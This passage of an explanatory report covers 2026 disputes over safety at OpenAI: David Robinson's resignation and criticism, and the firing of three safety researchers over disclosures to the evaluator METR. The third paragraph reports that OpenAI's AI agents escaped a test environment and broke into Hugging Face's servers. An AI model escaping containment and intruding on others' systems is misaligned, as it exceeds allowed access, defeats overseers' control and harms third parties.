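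David Robinson's resignation also raised doubts about product safety. He had led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, and in an Atlantic essay on 3 October he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He said OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices. A week later Robinson told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

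Robinson's criticism closely resembles Leike's, but he had worked on the models OpenAI was releasing, and the company had the clearest business reason to be careful with those.

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The three had already written, in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

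Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in after some of its own AI agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to ensure AI systems can be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but didn't say what the three had disclosed.

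Without that information, outsiders can't tell which side is right. The dispute resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's in April 2024. OpenAI accused him of leaking, but he later said the company had told him that a memo he wrote about its security was the reason it fired him instead of warning him.

The Right to Warn principles might not have protected Korbak either. The fourth principle covers people who go public after other ways of raising concerns have failed, but he says he was talking to an evaluator that OpenAI had invited in.
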